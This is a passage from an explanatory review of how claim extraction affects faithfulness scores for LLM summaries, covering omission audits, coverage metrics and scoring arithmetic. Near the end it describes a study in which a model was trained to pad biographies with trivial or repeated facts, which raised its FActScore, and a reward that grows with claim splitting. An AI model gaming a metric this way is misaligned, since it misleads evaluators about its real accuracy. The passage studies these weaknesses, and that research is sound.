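The readers saw only the claims, not the summaries, so they could notice that an important event was missing but couldn't notice a false statement in a sentence that GPT-4 had dropped. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that the dropped sentences were faithful.

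Generic statements can also be false. Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type, and 11.2% of the labels were "high-level", a category for themes, setting and narrative style. A claim could have more than one label, so the share of claims with this label was probably higher. One such claim described a largely linear novel as non-linear and full of flashbacks. A reader also complained that the claims about another book focused on the digital age, although the story wasn't set in the modern world. The researchers traced this to the author's social media accounts at the end of the book.

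These errors are more specific than "intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", which could describe almost any thriller. All 12 omitted sentences may have been equally generic, but the prompt had no rule about generic statements, and GPT-4 treated them inconsistently. It kept a claim that Rebecca Ross's fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* is a testament to human endurance, love and loyalty, but dropped a similar sentence from the same summary about strength of character, family obligations and professional rivalries. Readers complained about vague or generic claims in 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same share of Mixtral's, so many other generic statements survived extraction.

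### Comparing a summary with its claims

Kim and colleagues published all five summaries of *Divine Rivals* alongside the claims. In the novel, a journalist called Iris Winnow becomes a war correspondent and searches for her brother Forest, who has gone to fight in a war between the gods Enva and Dacre. Mixtral's summary has 24 sentences, and three of them have no counterpart among its 23 claims:

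- Iris, determined to uncover the truth about the war, "finds solace in her resolve".
- Iris wanted to write about the soldiers' bravery, while Forest wanted to expose how Enva manipulated young people to fuel the war.
- Iris, Roman and their companions gather to help defend the town of Avalon Bluff, and tensions rise over stolen supply kits and the distracted behaviour of a character called Keegan.

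Only the sentence about Iris's resolve is generic. The other two describe specific events and opinions. The three omitted sentences make up 12.5% of the summary's 24, more than three times the average in the audit. The researchers don't say whether this summary was one of the 20 they audited. If it was, the two specific sentences could account for all the omitted sentences that they classed as minor details. If it wasn't, the audit may have missed summaries that lost a larger share of their sentences.

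The sentence about the siblings may also be false. According to GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the same book, people believed Forest was fighting for Enva, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to expose her. No reader judged the sentence, because the only related claim is that Iris and Forest "had differing views" on the war and Enva, and that claim could be judged faithful no matter what they disagreed about.

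GPT-4 also lost content from sentences that it did turn into claims. The table shows examples from three of the summaries.

| Summary by | What the summary says | What the claims say | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | The siblings' different views drove them apart | They had different views | The consequence |
| Mixtral | The town prepares to fight an unknown enemy, Dacre | The town prepares to fight "an unknown enemy"; "Dacre, the god of the Underlings" | The enemy's identity |
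| Claude 3 Opus | Iris becomes a war correspondent to find Forest | She decides to become one after not hearing from him for months | Her purpose |
| Claude 3 Opus | Dacre senses Roman's strong spirit and decides to heal him | Dacre finds Roman dying and decides to heal him | Dacre's reason |
| GPT-4 | Roman's injury leads Iris to realize that he is Carver | She realizes this after his injury | The cause |

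Counting omitted sentences would miss all of these losses, since each sentence has at least one claim. The fragment about Dacre may be a formatting error. The prompt separates claims with hyphens, and Mixtral's sentence has a hyphen before Dacre's name, so a program may have split one claim in two.

In two of the examples, GPT-4 replaced a purpose or a cause with "after", even though the prompt asked for causal context. The weaker claim passes whenever the events happened in that order, so it can hide a false cause in the summary. Cause and effect accounted for another 11.2% of the labels on unfaithful claims. One claim said that a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend, Alan Bushy, became a murder suspect because the killings were so meticulous. The reader rejected it because the real reason was his abuse of her. If GPT-4 had written only that he became a suspect, the claim would have passed.

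### Audits of other kinds of text

Omission rates depend heavily on the text and the extractor. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, auditors found that extraction missed almost no claims in long answers. Of the 410 extracted claims, one misstated the answer and 13 needed surrounding context. But the answers were biographies and lists of facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, which probably contain fewer motives and themes than a summary of a novel. The researchers also discarded subjective claims between extraction and evaluation, and their recall figure doesn't include this loss.

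*Peerify* (2026), which presents a test collection for checking statements in peer reviews, reports much larger differences between extractors. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small model, partly because larger ones would have cost more to run. Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 0.707, compared with 0.915 for GPT-5-mini, and most of the gap was in recall. Qwen3-4B's F1 score and its precision of 0.889 imply a recall of about 0.59. *Peerify* then filtered out speculative statements, rhetorical questions and unverifiable commentary. Peer reviews mix facts with questions and recommendations, so the model's recall on summaries could be quite different.

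Some omissions result from a fixed limit on the number of claims. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer, so a three-sentence answer and a thirty-sentence answer have the same limit. The book summaries had an average of 24 claims, so this limit would exclude more than half of the claims in an average summary unless the extractor merged some.

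### Losses that change the verdict

An audit shows what is missing but not whether the omission affects the checker's verdict. Hu and colleagues examined cases in which a checker judged the whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after an extractor had split it into claims. They derived four categories of error from these cases. The texts were Wikipedia sentences, political claims and chatbot answers rather than summaries.

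| Category | What the extractor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of context | Leaves out a core claim, a key detail or a logical relation | Keeps two government actions but drops the reason for them |
| Ambiguity | Writes claims that are unclear on their own | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
| Over-decomposition | Repeats information or splits simple facts too far | "I am an AI language model" |
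| Alteration of meaning | Adds, changes or contradicts something | Turns "founded" into "did not establish or found" |

Claim extraction can drop a false statement entirely. In one example, the original text says other countries have proved the US Food and Drug Administration wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. The extractor returned three claims: other countries have proved something, the agency withdrew its approval, and hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug. A checker could accept all three without judging whether the agency was wrong.

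Altering a statement can have the same effect. One text contained the false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor returned claims that they had not founded these institutions, so a checker would find the claims true and miss the error. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* instructs the model to copy statements as written, even if they are implausible or contradictory.

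To see how common the errors were, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify errors in the output of the FActScore and VeriScore extraction prompts. People who reviewed 100 of its judgements agreed with 83% of them. FActScore's prompt, which is designed to produce small claims, led to far more over-decomposition. VeriScore's prompt, which is designed to produce verifiable claims, more often left out context. With FActScore's prompt, ambiguity was more common when the original text was a short claim than when it was a longer answer. These results don't measure how often each kind of error changes a verdict, and GPT-4o may have counted some of VeriScore's deliberate exclusions as errors.

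People can disagree about whether an omission matters. Hu and colleagues say the extracted claims miss key information because they drop the remark about what the Su-57's success would depend on. Kim and colleagues might well have called that remark a generic statement, since it would be true of almost any fighter aircraft. The proportion of omissions judged harmless therefore depends partly on who judges them.

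### Cause and order

A missing relation can mislead a checker even if the claims include every fact. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, a text says that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron's comments on Islam. The extractor returned the cancellations and deportations but not the reason. The researchers' corrected version repeats the reason in each claim. A checker can then test the reason, but if it is false, one error makes both claims fail.

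Some extraction methods remove causes on purpose. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammar program to find claims that are not atomic. The program flags any claim with an adverbial clause, which normally includes clauses beginning with "because", and a repair step splits the claim there. In the pool summary, this would separate the vote from the cracks in the roof. The system also checks that names, dates and numbers survive the split, but this check wouldn't detect the loss of "because".

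Splitting a sentence can also separate details that are true only together. Hu and colleagues discuss a sentence in which North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean. The extractor wrote a separate claim for each continent, so a reader could think each one surrounds the ocean by itself. A strict checker might reject all three claims even though the original sentence was right.

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a summary presents true events in the wrong order. They collected 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in order and then wrote new versions that rearranged them to different degrees. In their example, Mike's violence leads to a breakup, and Amy goes out with John afterwards. The rearranged version invents no events but makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence.

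The researchers then measured how well different methods scored the correct summaries above the rearranged ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts and their order | 65.3 |

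FActScore did no better than chance, while the same language model scored almost 14 points higher when it judged the whole summary. The prompts also differed, but the result is strong evidence that checking facts separately misses errors in their order.

DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, puts the order back. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as an octopus having three hearts, and checks each fact. It then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is

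α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D,

where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_O is the score for their order, and S_D is the share of descriptive facts that the source supports. S_O is 1 minus the proportion of pairs of events that are in the wrong order.

Suppose a summary contains only Amy's three events, in the order outing, violence, breakup. The outing should come after the other two events, so two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and S_O is 1/3. All the events are true, so S_E is 1, and α is also 1 because there are no descriptive facts. DoveScore is therefore 0.33, while the plain share of supported claims is 1.

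DoveScore beat judging the whole summary by only about one point, and neither method was reliable. The misleading summaries were also deliberately generated with a language model, so they don't show how often ordinary summaries get the order wrong. The book study suggests this happens often. In their general comments, Kim and colleagues' readers criticized the chronology of 33.3% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 61.5% of Mixtral's. Some of these complaints may have been about how the claims were arranged rather than what they implied. But if each event is described accurately, a faithfulness score based on separate verdicts won't reflect the problem.

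Many newer systems still treat claims as independent. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which concerns financial questions, generates up to eight unlinked claims and gathers evidence for each one separately. It presents this as an advantage because people can inspect the verdict on each claim and a false figure can't be masked by an otherwise accurate account. A summary checker could keep these benefits and add a separate check of causes and the order of events, as DoveScore does for order.

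### Hedging and attribution

Summaries often report what someone said or how certain they were, and extraction can lose this too. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* treats "X predicts Y" as a verifiable statement about X, even if Y is speculative, but it excludes speculation that the text doesn't attribute to anyone. An extractor following this prompt should keep "Engineers warned that the roof might collapse" if the pool summary included it, but drop "The roof might collapse" on its own. If the newspaper item reported that engineers had ruled out a collapse, both sentences would misrepresent it, but only the first would reach the checker.

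The same prompt excludes statements that information is lacking. That makes sense for fact-checking, because it is hard to prove that nobody knows something. But in a faithfulness check, "The cost of repairs is unknown" would clearly be an error, because the newspaper item gives a figure of £2 million.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results, uses a prompt with similar rules. The extractor has to preserve who warned or found something when this is part of the meaning. It can turn vague text into an equally vague claim or omit it. Under both prompts, the extractor also has to take only the specific fact from a sentence that mixes it with generic language. From "In a popular move, the council voted on Tuesday to close the pool", an extractor might keep only the vote and drop "popular", which the petition casts doubt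 on.

Losing an attribution can also make a faithful summary look wrong. If a source reports that residents called the closure illegal, a summary can repeat the accusation accurately. But if the extractor returns only "The closure was illegal", the source doesn't support that claim. Prompt rules about attribution should reduce such mistakes, but the model may not follow them. An audit could test this by counting every "said", "may" and "because" in the summaries and checking how many remain in the claims.

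## How missing content and missing context are measured

In the FABLES study, Kim and colleagues compared 20 book summaries by hand with the claims GPT-4 had extracted from them, and found that GPT-4 had omitted 3.8% of the sentences. An automatic measure could cover thousands of texts, but it would have to compare the claims with the original sentence, a list of everything the sentence states, or a list of claims written by people. DecompScore only counts supported claims, so it can't show what is missing.

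Accurate claims don't guarantee high recall either. *ReqGenX* (2026) had language models split software requirements documents into short statements. For most combinations of model and dataset, less than 3% of the statements were unsupported by the documents, but the models still left out or changed some of the information.

### Sentences and elements

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that bases its answers on web searches. They checked whether the text supports the extracted claims, whether the claims cover everything verifiable in the text, and whether each claim contains the context that a checker needs.

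Coverage is easiest to measure by sentence. Annotators marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and an extractor received credit for a sentence if it returned at least one claim from it. But this measure can't distinguish a good list of claims from a bad one. For example, given the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one extractor returns the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another returns the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both get full credit, although the first leaves out both numbers.

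Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how well the claims cover a sentence's elements, which are its individual pieces of information. GPT-4o listed the elements of each sentence and labelled each one as verifiable or not. It was then given a second prompt to decide whether the claims covered each element, explicitly or by implication. Element recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims cover. Element precision is the share of covered elements that are verifiable. An unverifiable element counts as covered only if a claim states it explicitly.

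The flag sentence has two verifiable elements, the stars and the stripes, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". The list with the numbers has a recall and a precision of 2/2. The other list has a recall of 0/2 and a precision of 0/1.

The table shows the results for all four extractors, each of which used GPT-4o. DnD is the prompt from DnDScore.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims the text supports | Sentence recall | Element recall | Element precision |
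|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 56.1% | 98.6% |

DnD and SAFE score almost perfectly when coverage is measured by sentence, because they returned claims for nearly every sentence, including those with no factual content. When coverage is measured by element, they missed 8% and 13% of the verifiable content, respectively. Their precision is lower mostly because they kept opinions and vague remarks. This doesn't mean they invented a fifth of their claims. The support column separately measures whether claims are supported.

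A faithfulness check may need to cover opinions as well as verifiable facts. The published rates imply that about 79% of the elements were verifiable. From this, we can estimate that DnD kept about 90% of all elements, verifiable or not, compared with 85% for SAFE, 72% for Claimify and 45% for VeriScore. Claimify has the best balance for selecting verifiable facts, but DnD would leave the least unchecked.

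VeriScore's recall is low partly by design, because it accepts only claims about specific events and states, a narrower definition of "verifiable" than the test's. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote both the test's definition and Claimify's, so the test suits Claimify better. VeriScore also seems to have lost details from sentences it accepted. It returned at least one claim for 67.8% of the sentences with factual content. If it had kept every verifiable element in those sentences, and they had as many elements on average as the others, its element recall would have been about 68% rather than 56.1%.

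Two exclusions may make the results look slightly better than they should. The researchers left out sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, where it would have covered nothing. Their counts suggest that this affected only about 1% of sentences, not counting fragments and other invalid text that they excluded anyway. For the element scores, they also used only the 81% of sentences where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on whether there was anything to verify. The dropped sentences were probably harder than average.

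### Testing for missing context

An extractor can keep every fact and still produce claims that mislead a checker. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which Jane Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear on its own. But a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and would then reject the claim even though the original sentence was right.

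A claim can also look incomplete even though its meaning is clear. The claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits. An annotator might mark this claim as incomplete and the one about Smith as complete, although only the claim about Smith would cause a problem.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context changes the verdict:

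1. GPT-4o writes a full version of the claim with as much context as the question and the nearby text provide, or reports that there is nothing to add. The full version has to imply the original claim. For the John Smith example, it would mention the podcast episode and its subject.
2. A search system looks for evidence separately for the short claim and the full version. The researchers tried Google, with five queries per claim, and Bing, with one.
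3. GPT-4o decides whether each set of evidence supports its own version. If the evidence for the short claim supports it, the model also checks whether that evidence supports the full version.

The table shows the possible outcomes and how often each occurred for Claimify with Google.

| Outcome | Desirable? | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim already had all its context | Yes | 16.3% |
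| Both versions pass, and the short claim's evidence supports the full version | Yes | 47.6% |
| The full version fails on its own evidence but passes on the short claim's | Yes | 5.8% |
| Both versions fail | Yes | 10.8% |
| Both versions pass, but the short claim's evidence doesn't support the full version | No | 7.9% |
| Only the short claim passes | No | 6.5% |
| Only the full version passes | No | 5.0% |

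When both versions are supported by different evidence, the verdict can be correct but based on the wrong evidence. In the paper's example, a text describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but the extractor returns only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A checker could confirm this with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

With Google, the share of desirable outcomes was 80.6% for Claimify, 78.4% for DnD, 78.3% for VeriScore and 78.2% for SAFE. With Bing, Claimify scored 80.5% and the others between 78.6% and 79.3%. Claimify's lead was at most 2.4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant except over VeriScore with Bing. More than 80% of Claimify's claims could have included more context, but adding it changed the verdict for only 11.5%.

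Some of those changes may be due to the search rather than the claim. In 5.8% of cases, the search for the full version missed support that the search for the short claim had found. The full versions were mostly sound. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 of GPT-4o's outputs from the first step and accepted 76. In three of the four they rejected, GPT-4o had added information from outside the text.

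The test would be simpler for summaries, because the checker would compare both versions with the same source. The full version implies the short one, so a source that supports the full version must also support the short one. If only the full version passes, the checker has made a mistake. The important case is when the short version passes but the full version fails. Suppose the pool summary said that repairs to the roof alone would cost £2 million, when the newspaper item gave that figure for the whole pool. The claim "Repairs to the pool would cost £2 million" would pass, but the full version would fail and reveal the error.

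### Comparing claims with the original sentence

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) measures missing content without a list of elements. Its completeness score is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that all the claims, joined together, support the original text. If the claims omit something in the text, they can't fully support it, so the score should fall. This applies to opinions and causes as well as facts, which suits a faithfulness check. But a single probability doesn't show what is missing.

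General entailment models were not accurate enough for this task, so Huang trained a new one. Huang used Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to split the opening summaries of 180 Wikipedia articles into smaller and smaller claims. To train the new model to recognize missing content, Huang used complete sets of claims as positive examples and sets with some claims deleted as negative ones. Similar examples trained it to judge whether the text supported each claim and whether claims overlapped.

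On new examples made in the same way, the trained model was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 89.5–94.3% for four existing models. On MultiNLI, a general entailment test, it scored only 72.0%, while the existing models scored between 81% and 94%, so it may be less reliable on text unlike its training examples. Qwen3-32B had the highest completeness score of the extractors that Huang tested, at 95.7%. It may be the best of them, or the score may favour it because the scoring model learned what a complete list looks like from Qwen3-32B's own splits.

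### Comparing claims with a reference list

Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025), in *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, compare extracted claims with claims written by people. Their dataset, FEVERFact, contains about 4,400 Wikipedia sentences and 17,000 human-written claims from an earlier fact-checking project. If G is the set of human claims and C the set of extracted ones, then

Coverage = the average, over each claim g in G, of how well C supports g;

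Focus = the average, over each claim c in C, of how well G supports c.

The support score comes from AlignScore, a model that estimates how consistent one text is with another. Coverage works like recall and Focus like precision.

In one FEVERFact sentence, Mother Teresa lives in Macedonia for eighteen years, moves to Ireland, and then moves to India, where she spends most of her life. The human-written claims are that she lived in Macedonia for eighteen years, that she lived in Ireland, and that she lived most of her life in India. An extractor that returned only the claims about Ireland and India would have a Coverage of about 2/3. But the human-written claims don't include the order of the moves, so an extractor that left it out could still have a Coverage of 1.

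This is a general weakness of the dataset. The original annotators were told to write two to five claims per sentence, and their claims contain only about 67% of the words in the names and other entities that the sentences mention. An extractor could miss a lot of content and still get perfect Coverage, while one that found more than the annotators did would score lower on Focus. *PaperTrail* (2026), which extracts claims from scientific papers, says its measured precision is probably too low for the same reason, and notes that no dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts.

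GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.81 for Coverage but only 0.21 for Focus. Its Focus was low largely because it received three sentences with no indication that the human claims came only from the middle one, so it extracted claims from all three. A smaller model trained on FEVERFact learned to extract claims mainly from the middle sentence and scored 0.63 for Coverage and 0.58 for Focus.

Ullrich and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgements on 40 texts and 1,110 extracted claims. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.22 for Coverage and 0.23 for Focus, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors this large make the score unreliable for a single text, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when scores are averaged over many texts. The human and automatic scores ranked the five extractors in the same order when Coverage and Focus were combined.

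CREDENCE, by Tran and colleagues, also uses reference claims but compares the extracted claims with them by meaning. An embedding model turns each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. Recall is the average similarity between each reference claim and its closest extracted claim. Precision is the average similarity between each extracted claim and its closest reference claim. The two are combined into a score called Semantic-F1, which credits paraphrases that a measure based on shared words would penalize.

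Claims about the same subject can be similar even if one lacks an important detail, so weak claim lists still score well. A program that only split the text into sentences averaged 0.81 across three datasets, while the language models with CREDENCE's prompt averaged 0.88 to 0.90. In a human test with 82 pairs of claim lists, Semantic-F1 matched the annotators' preference in 45 pairs and a word-overlap measure in 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

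CREDENCE also measures an entity preservation rate, which needs no reference list. This is the share of names, dates and numbers in the original sentence that appear in at least one claim. On news text, Gemini 2.5 Flash initially kept 84.4% of them. Giving it a list of the missing ones and having it try again raised the rate to 99.8% with little extra work.

### One sentence, seven measures

Tran and colleagues use the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline". An extractor might split it into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline", which loses the causal link. A worse extractor might also drop the time. The table shows what each measure should detect if the models behind it make no mistakes.

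| Measure | Only the cause is missing | The cause and the time are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level coverage | Nothing | Nothing |
| Element-level coverage | The cause, if it is on the list of elements | The time, and the cause if it is on the list |
| Missing-context test | A problem only if adding the cause or time to a claim changes its verdict | The same |
| Completeness (DecMetrics) | That something is missing | That something is missing |
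| Coverage (FEVERFact) | The cause, if a human claim states it | Whichever details the human claims state |
| Semantic-F1 (CREDENCE) | A slightly lower score, if the reference includes the cause | A somewhat lower score, if the reference includes both |
| Entity preservation (CREDENCE) | Nothing | The time |

Even the better split leaves the claim about the website without a time. The split still gets a perfect entity preservation score because the time appears in the other claim. The missing-context test could detect the problem if the website had gone offline several times and the evidence concerned a different occasion.

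Completeness is the only measure in the table that should always detect the missing causal link without relying on anyone's list. In practice, it may miss it, because an entailment model might treat two neighbouring claims about a crash and an outage as implying that one caused the other.

### Using a model to judge a model

In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, GPT-4o extracted the claims, listed the elements and judged whether the claims covered them. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a certain kind of content, that content could be missing from both the claims and the elements, and the measured recall would be too high.

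The researchers checked the element lists for 80 randomly sampled sentences and accepted 76 (95%) as complete, accurate and correctly labelled. Two of the four faulty lists had left something out. One omitted the sentence's claim that Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on projects had led to products such as Gmail, so an extractor could have missed this connection without losing credit.

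For the 76 good lists, they also reviewed 806 decisions about whether the claims covered an element, and disagreed with 25 (3%). In 24 of those, GPT-4o had wrongly counted the element as covered, so it overstated coverage in the sample by about 3 percentage points. In one case, it combined the claims "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" to count a statement that music can release dopamine as covered. Errors of this size can't explain the 31-point gap in element recall between Claimify and VeriScore, but they make the 0.2-point gap between Claimify and SAFE meaningless.

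A judge from another model family might not share the extractor's weaknesses. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which splits claims to estimate how confident an AI agent should be in them, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B both to produce the splits and to judge them, and added Gemini-3.6 Flash as an outside judge. Neither extractor came close to perfect splits. The models had particular trouble rewriting a claim with context while keeping its meaning.

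Adding judges doesn't settle which omissions or distortions are real. Liu and colleagues, who developed TriQua, had two models look for qualifiers that changed the meaning of a fact or made it ambiguous. On the LongFact answers, Qwen3.5 found a problem in 2.2% of cases and GLM-5 in 1.6%. The rates were close, but the models agreed only moderately on which cases were faulty (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42). Liu and colleagues use such judgements to compare methods, not as correct labels.

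People can also correct a model's list. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators reviewed 1,168 facts from chatbot answers, with two people checking each fact. They added missing context and any facts the list had left out. The researchers chose answers where SAFE often lost the relations between facts, so the corrected lists should test for the losses that GPT-4o's elements can miss. Annotators who start from an existing list may still overlook what is missing from it.

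In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, experts rated claims extracted from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's prompt did about as well on completeness as VeriScore's prompt and the paper's own method, but nearly all its lists contained redundant claims. Some claims were also trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

A researcher can test a measure by removing a known detail from a good set of claims and checking whether the score changes. This doesn't require a complete list of what the text says. Huang's negative examples delete whole claims, but removing only a "because" or a "may" would be a harder test.

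## How omissions and claim size change scores

When an extractor drops a claim, the faithfulness score may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether the claim was faithful and how the procedure combines verdicts. Simple arithmetic gives limits on the change in score, even when nobody has checked the missing content.

### Omissions under the averaging rule

Let m be the share of a summary's content that the extractor omits, a the faithful share of the content it extracts, and b the faithful share of the content it omits. The procedure reports a, but the score for the whole summary is (1 − m) × a + m × b. The reported score is therefore too high by

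a − [(1 − m) × a + m × b] = m × (a − b).

A negative result means the reported score is too low. In the pool summary, dropping the closing remark removes one of ten single-fact claims, so m is 0.1. Eight of the nine remaining claims are faithful, so a is 0.89. The remark is unfaithful, so b is 0. The error is 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.09, which is the difference between the score without the remark (0.89) and the score with it (0.80).

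The next table applies the formula to a reported score of 90%.

| Faithful share of the omitted content | Error with 3.8% omitted | Error with 44% omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.4 points | −4.4 points |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +1.5 points | +17.6 points |
| 0% | +3.4 points | +39.6 points |

Suppose a summary scores 90% on its extracted claims. If extraction omitted 3.8% of the content, the share of sentences that GPT-4 omitted in the FABLES audit of book summaries, the true score must lie between 86.6% and 90.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it omitted 44%, the share of verifiable information that VeriScore missed in long chatbot answers, the true score could be anywhere from 50.4% to 94.4%. These ranges are only illustrations, because neither study measured how much of the omitted content was faithful, and researchers rarely do.

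Omissions can also change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 2 points higher than system B, and the extractor omits the same share of content from both. With 3.8% omitted, B is more faithful overall only if its omitted content is at least 51 points more faithful than A's. With 44% omitted, a difference of 2.6 points is enough.

An auditor could estimate b by judging a sample of the omitted content, and the sample could be small when m is small. If the estimate of b is off by 20 points, the corrected score is off by about 0.8 points when 3.8% of the content is omitted, but by 8.8 points when 44% is omitted.

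Whether omissions raise or lower the score depends partly on the checker. Most of the sentences GPT-4 omitted in the FABLES audit were generic statements. A lenient checker would accept most of these, so leaving them out would lower the score slightly. A strict checker would reject remarks the source never makes, so leaving them out would raise the score.

If the extractor omits every claim in a text, there is no share of supported claims to calculate, so researchers have to choose how to score the text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training language models to make fewer factual errors. A model trained with one of these methods answered in a few words, and VeriScore often extracted no claims from its answers to general questions. The average share of supported claims was 10.1% when the researchers scored those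 answers as zero and 78.1% when they excluded them.

### Omissions under the strict rule

Under the strict rule, losing a faithful claim makes no difference unless the checker would have wrongly rejected it. Losing a false claim can turn a failing summary into a passing one if the checker catches no other error.

The checker tests only the extracted claims, so the procedure can't catch an error that the extractor leaves out. Its recall on errors therefore can't exceed the extractor's recall on unfaithful content. Studies usually measure extraction recall on all content, which is a fair substitute only if the extractor drops errors about as often as it drops other content.

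Suppose the extractor keeps 88% of the errors, and the checker would flag 80% of all errors if it received them all. If whether the extractor keeps an error is independent of whether the checker would flag it, error recall is 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70. If the extractor drops only errors that the checker would have missed anyway, error recall stays at 0.80. If it drops only errors that the checker would have caught, error recall falls to 0.68.

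The next table uses the same figures to show how often an unfaithful summary would pass, assuming that the procedure catches or misses each error independently and never rejects a faithful claim.

| Errors in the summary | Passes if the extractor keeps everything | Passes if the extractor keeps 88% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Omissions therefore add most to the failure rate when a summary has a single error, and such summaries are probably common. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of summary sentences from leading models in 2025 were unfaithful. If errors occur independently at that rate, 46% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one unfaithful sentence, and about three-quarters of those contain exactly one.

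Claim size also matters under the strict rule, because each extra claim gives the checker another chance to reject something faithful. If it rejects 2% of faithful claims, a fully faithful summary passes 82% of the time when it has 10 claims, but only 45% of the time when it has 40. Smaller claims may be easier to judge, which would lower the rejection rate, but that rate would have to fall to about 0.5% to offset splitting the summary into four times as many claims.

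VeriScore, a widely used claim-checking procedure, is often wrong when it rejects a claim. Amatya and colleagues had two of their team label 300 claims from long answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore checked these claims against web search results, so wrong rejections may be rarer for summaries.

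### Claim size as a weight

Suppose a summary has two sentences. One is fully faithful, and the extractor splits it into five claims. The other has one error, and the extractor splits it into two claims, one of them false. The summary scores 1/2, or 50%, when scored by sentence and 6/7, or 86%, when scored by claim.

Part of the increase is partial credit, since the flawed sentence now counts as half right. If the two sentences still had equal weight, the score would be (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%. The remaining 11 points come from the faithful sentence having five claims out of seven. In general, if sentence i produces nᵢ claims and a share sᵢ of them is faithful, the score is

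(n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …),

so the weight of each sentence is proportional to the number of claims it produces.

The number of claims a fact produces doesn't reflect its importance. Suppose a summary of the council meeting correctly names five councillors who attended but wrongly states that the council voted to keep the pool open. The names produce five claims and the vote produces one, so the summary scores 83%. Finer splitting can also give an error more weight. If the extractor repeats the false detail in both claims from the flawed sentence above, the score falls from 86% to 71%.

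Averaging the claim scores within each sentence before averaging across sentences would remove this weighting, but the score would then depend on how the writer divided the text into sentences. These weights are one reason FActScore varies with the extraction method, although badly formed claims had a larger effect in the comparison by Wanner and colleagues. The weights can also change between runs of the same method. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

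Some formulas give a higher score when an answer is split into more claims, even if the share of supported claims stays the same. One training method that Amatya and colleagues tested has a reward that includes S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number of supported ones. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported (80%) gets 4/6, or 0.67. If the extractor splits the same answer into 20 claims and 16 are supported (also 80%), it gets 16/21, or 0.76.

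### Trivial and repeated claims

If each claim counts equally, a writer can raise a score by adding claims that are certain to pass. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious facts or rewordings of the same fact. Both kinds scored far higher on FActScore than the model's ordinary biographies.

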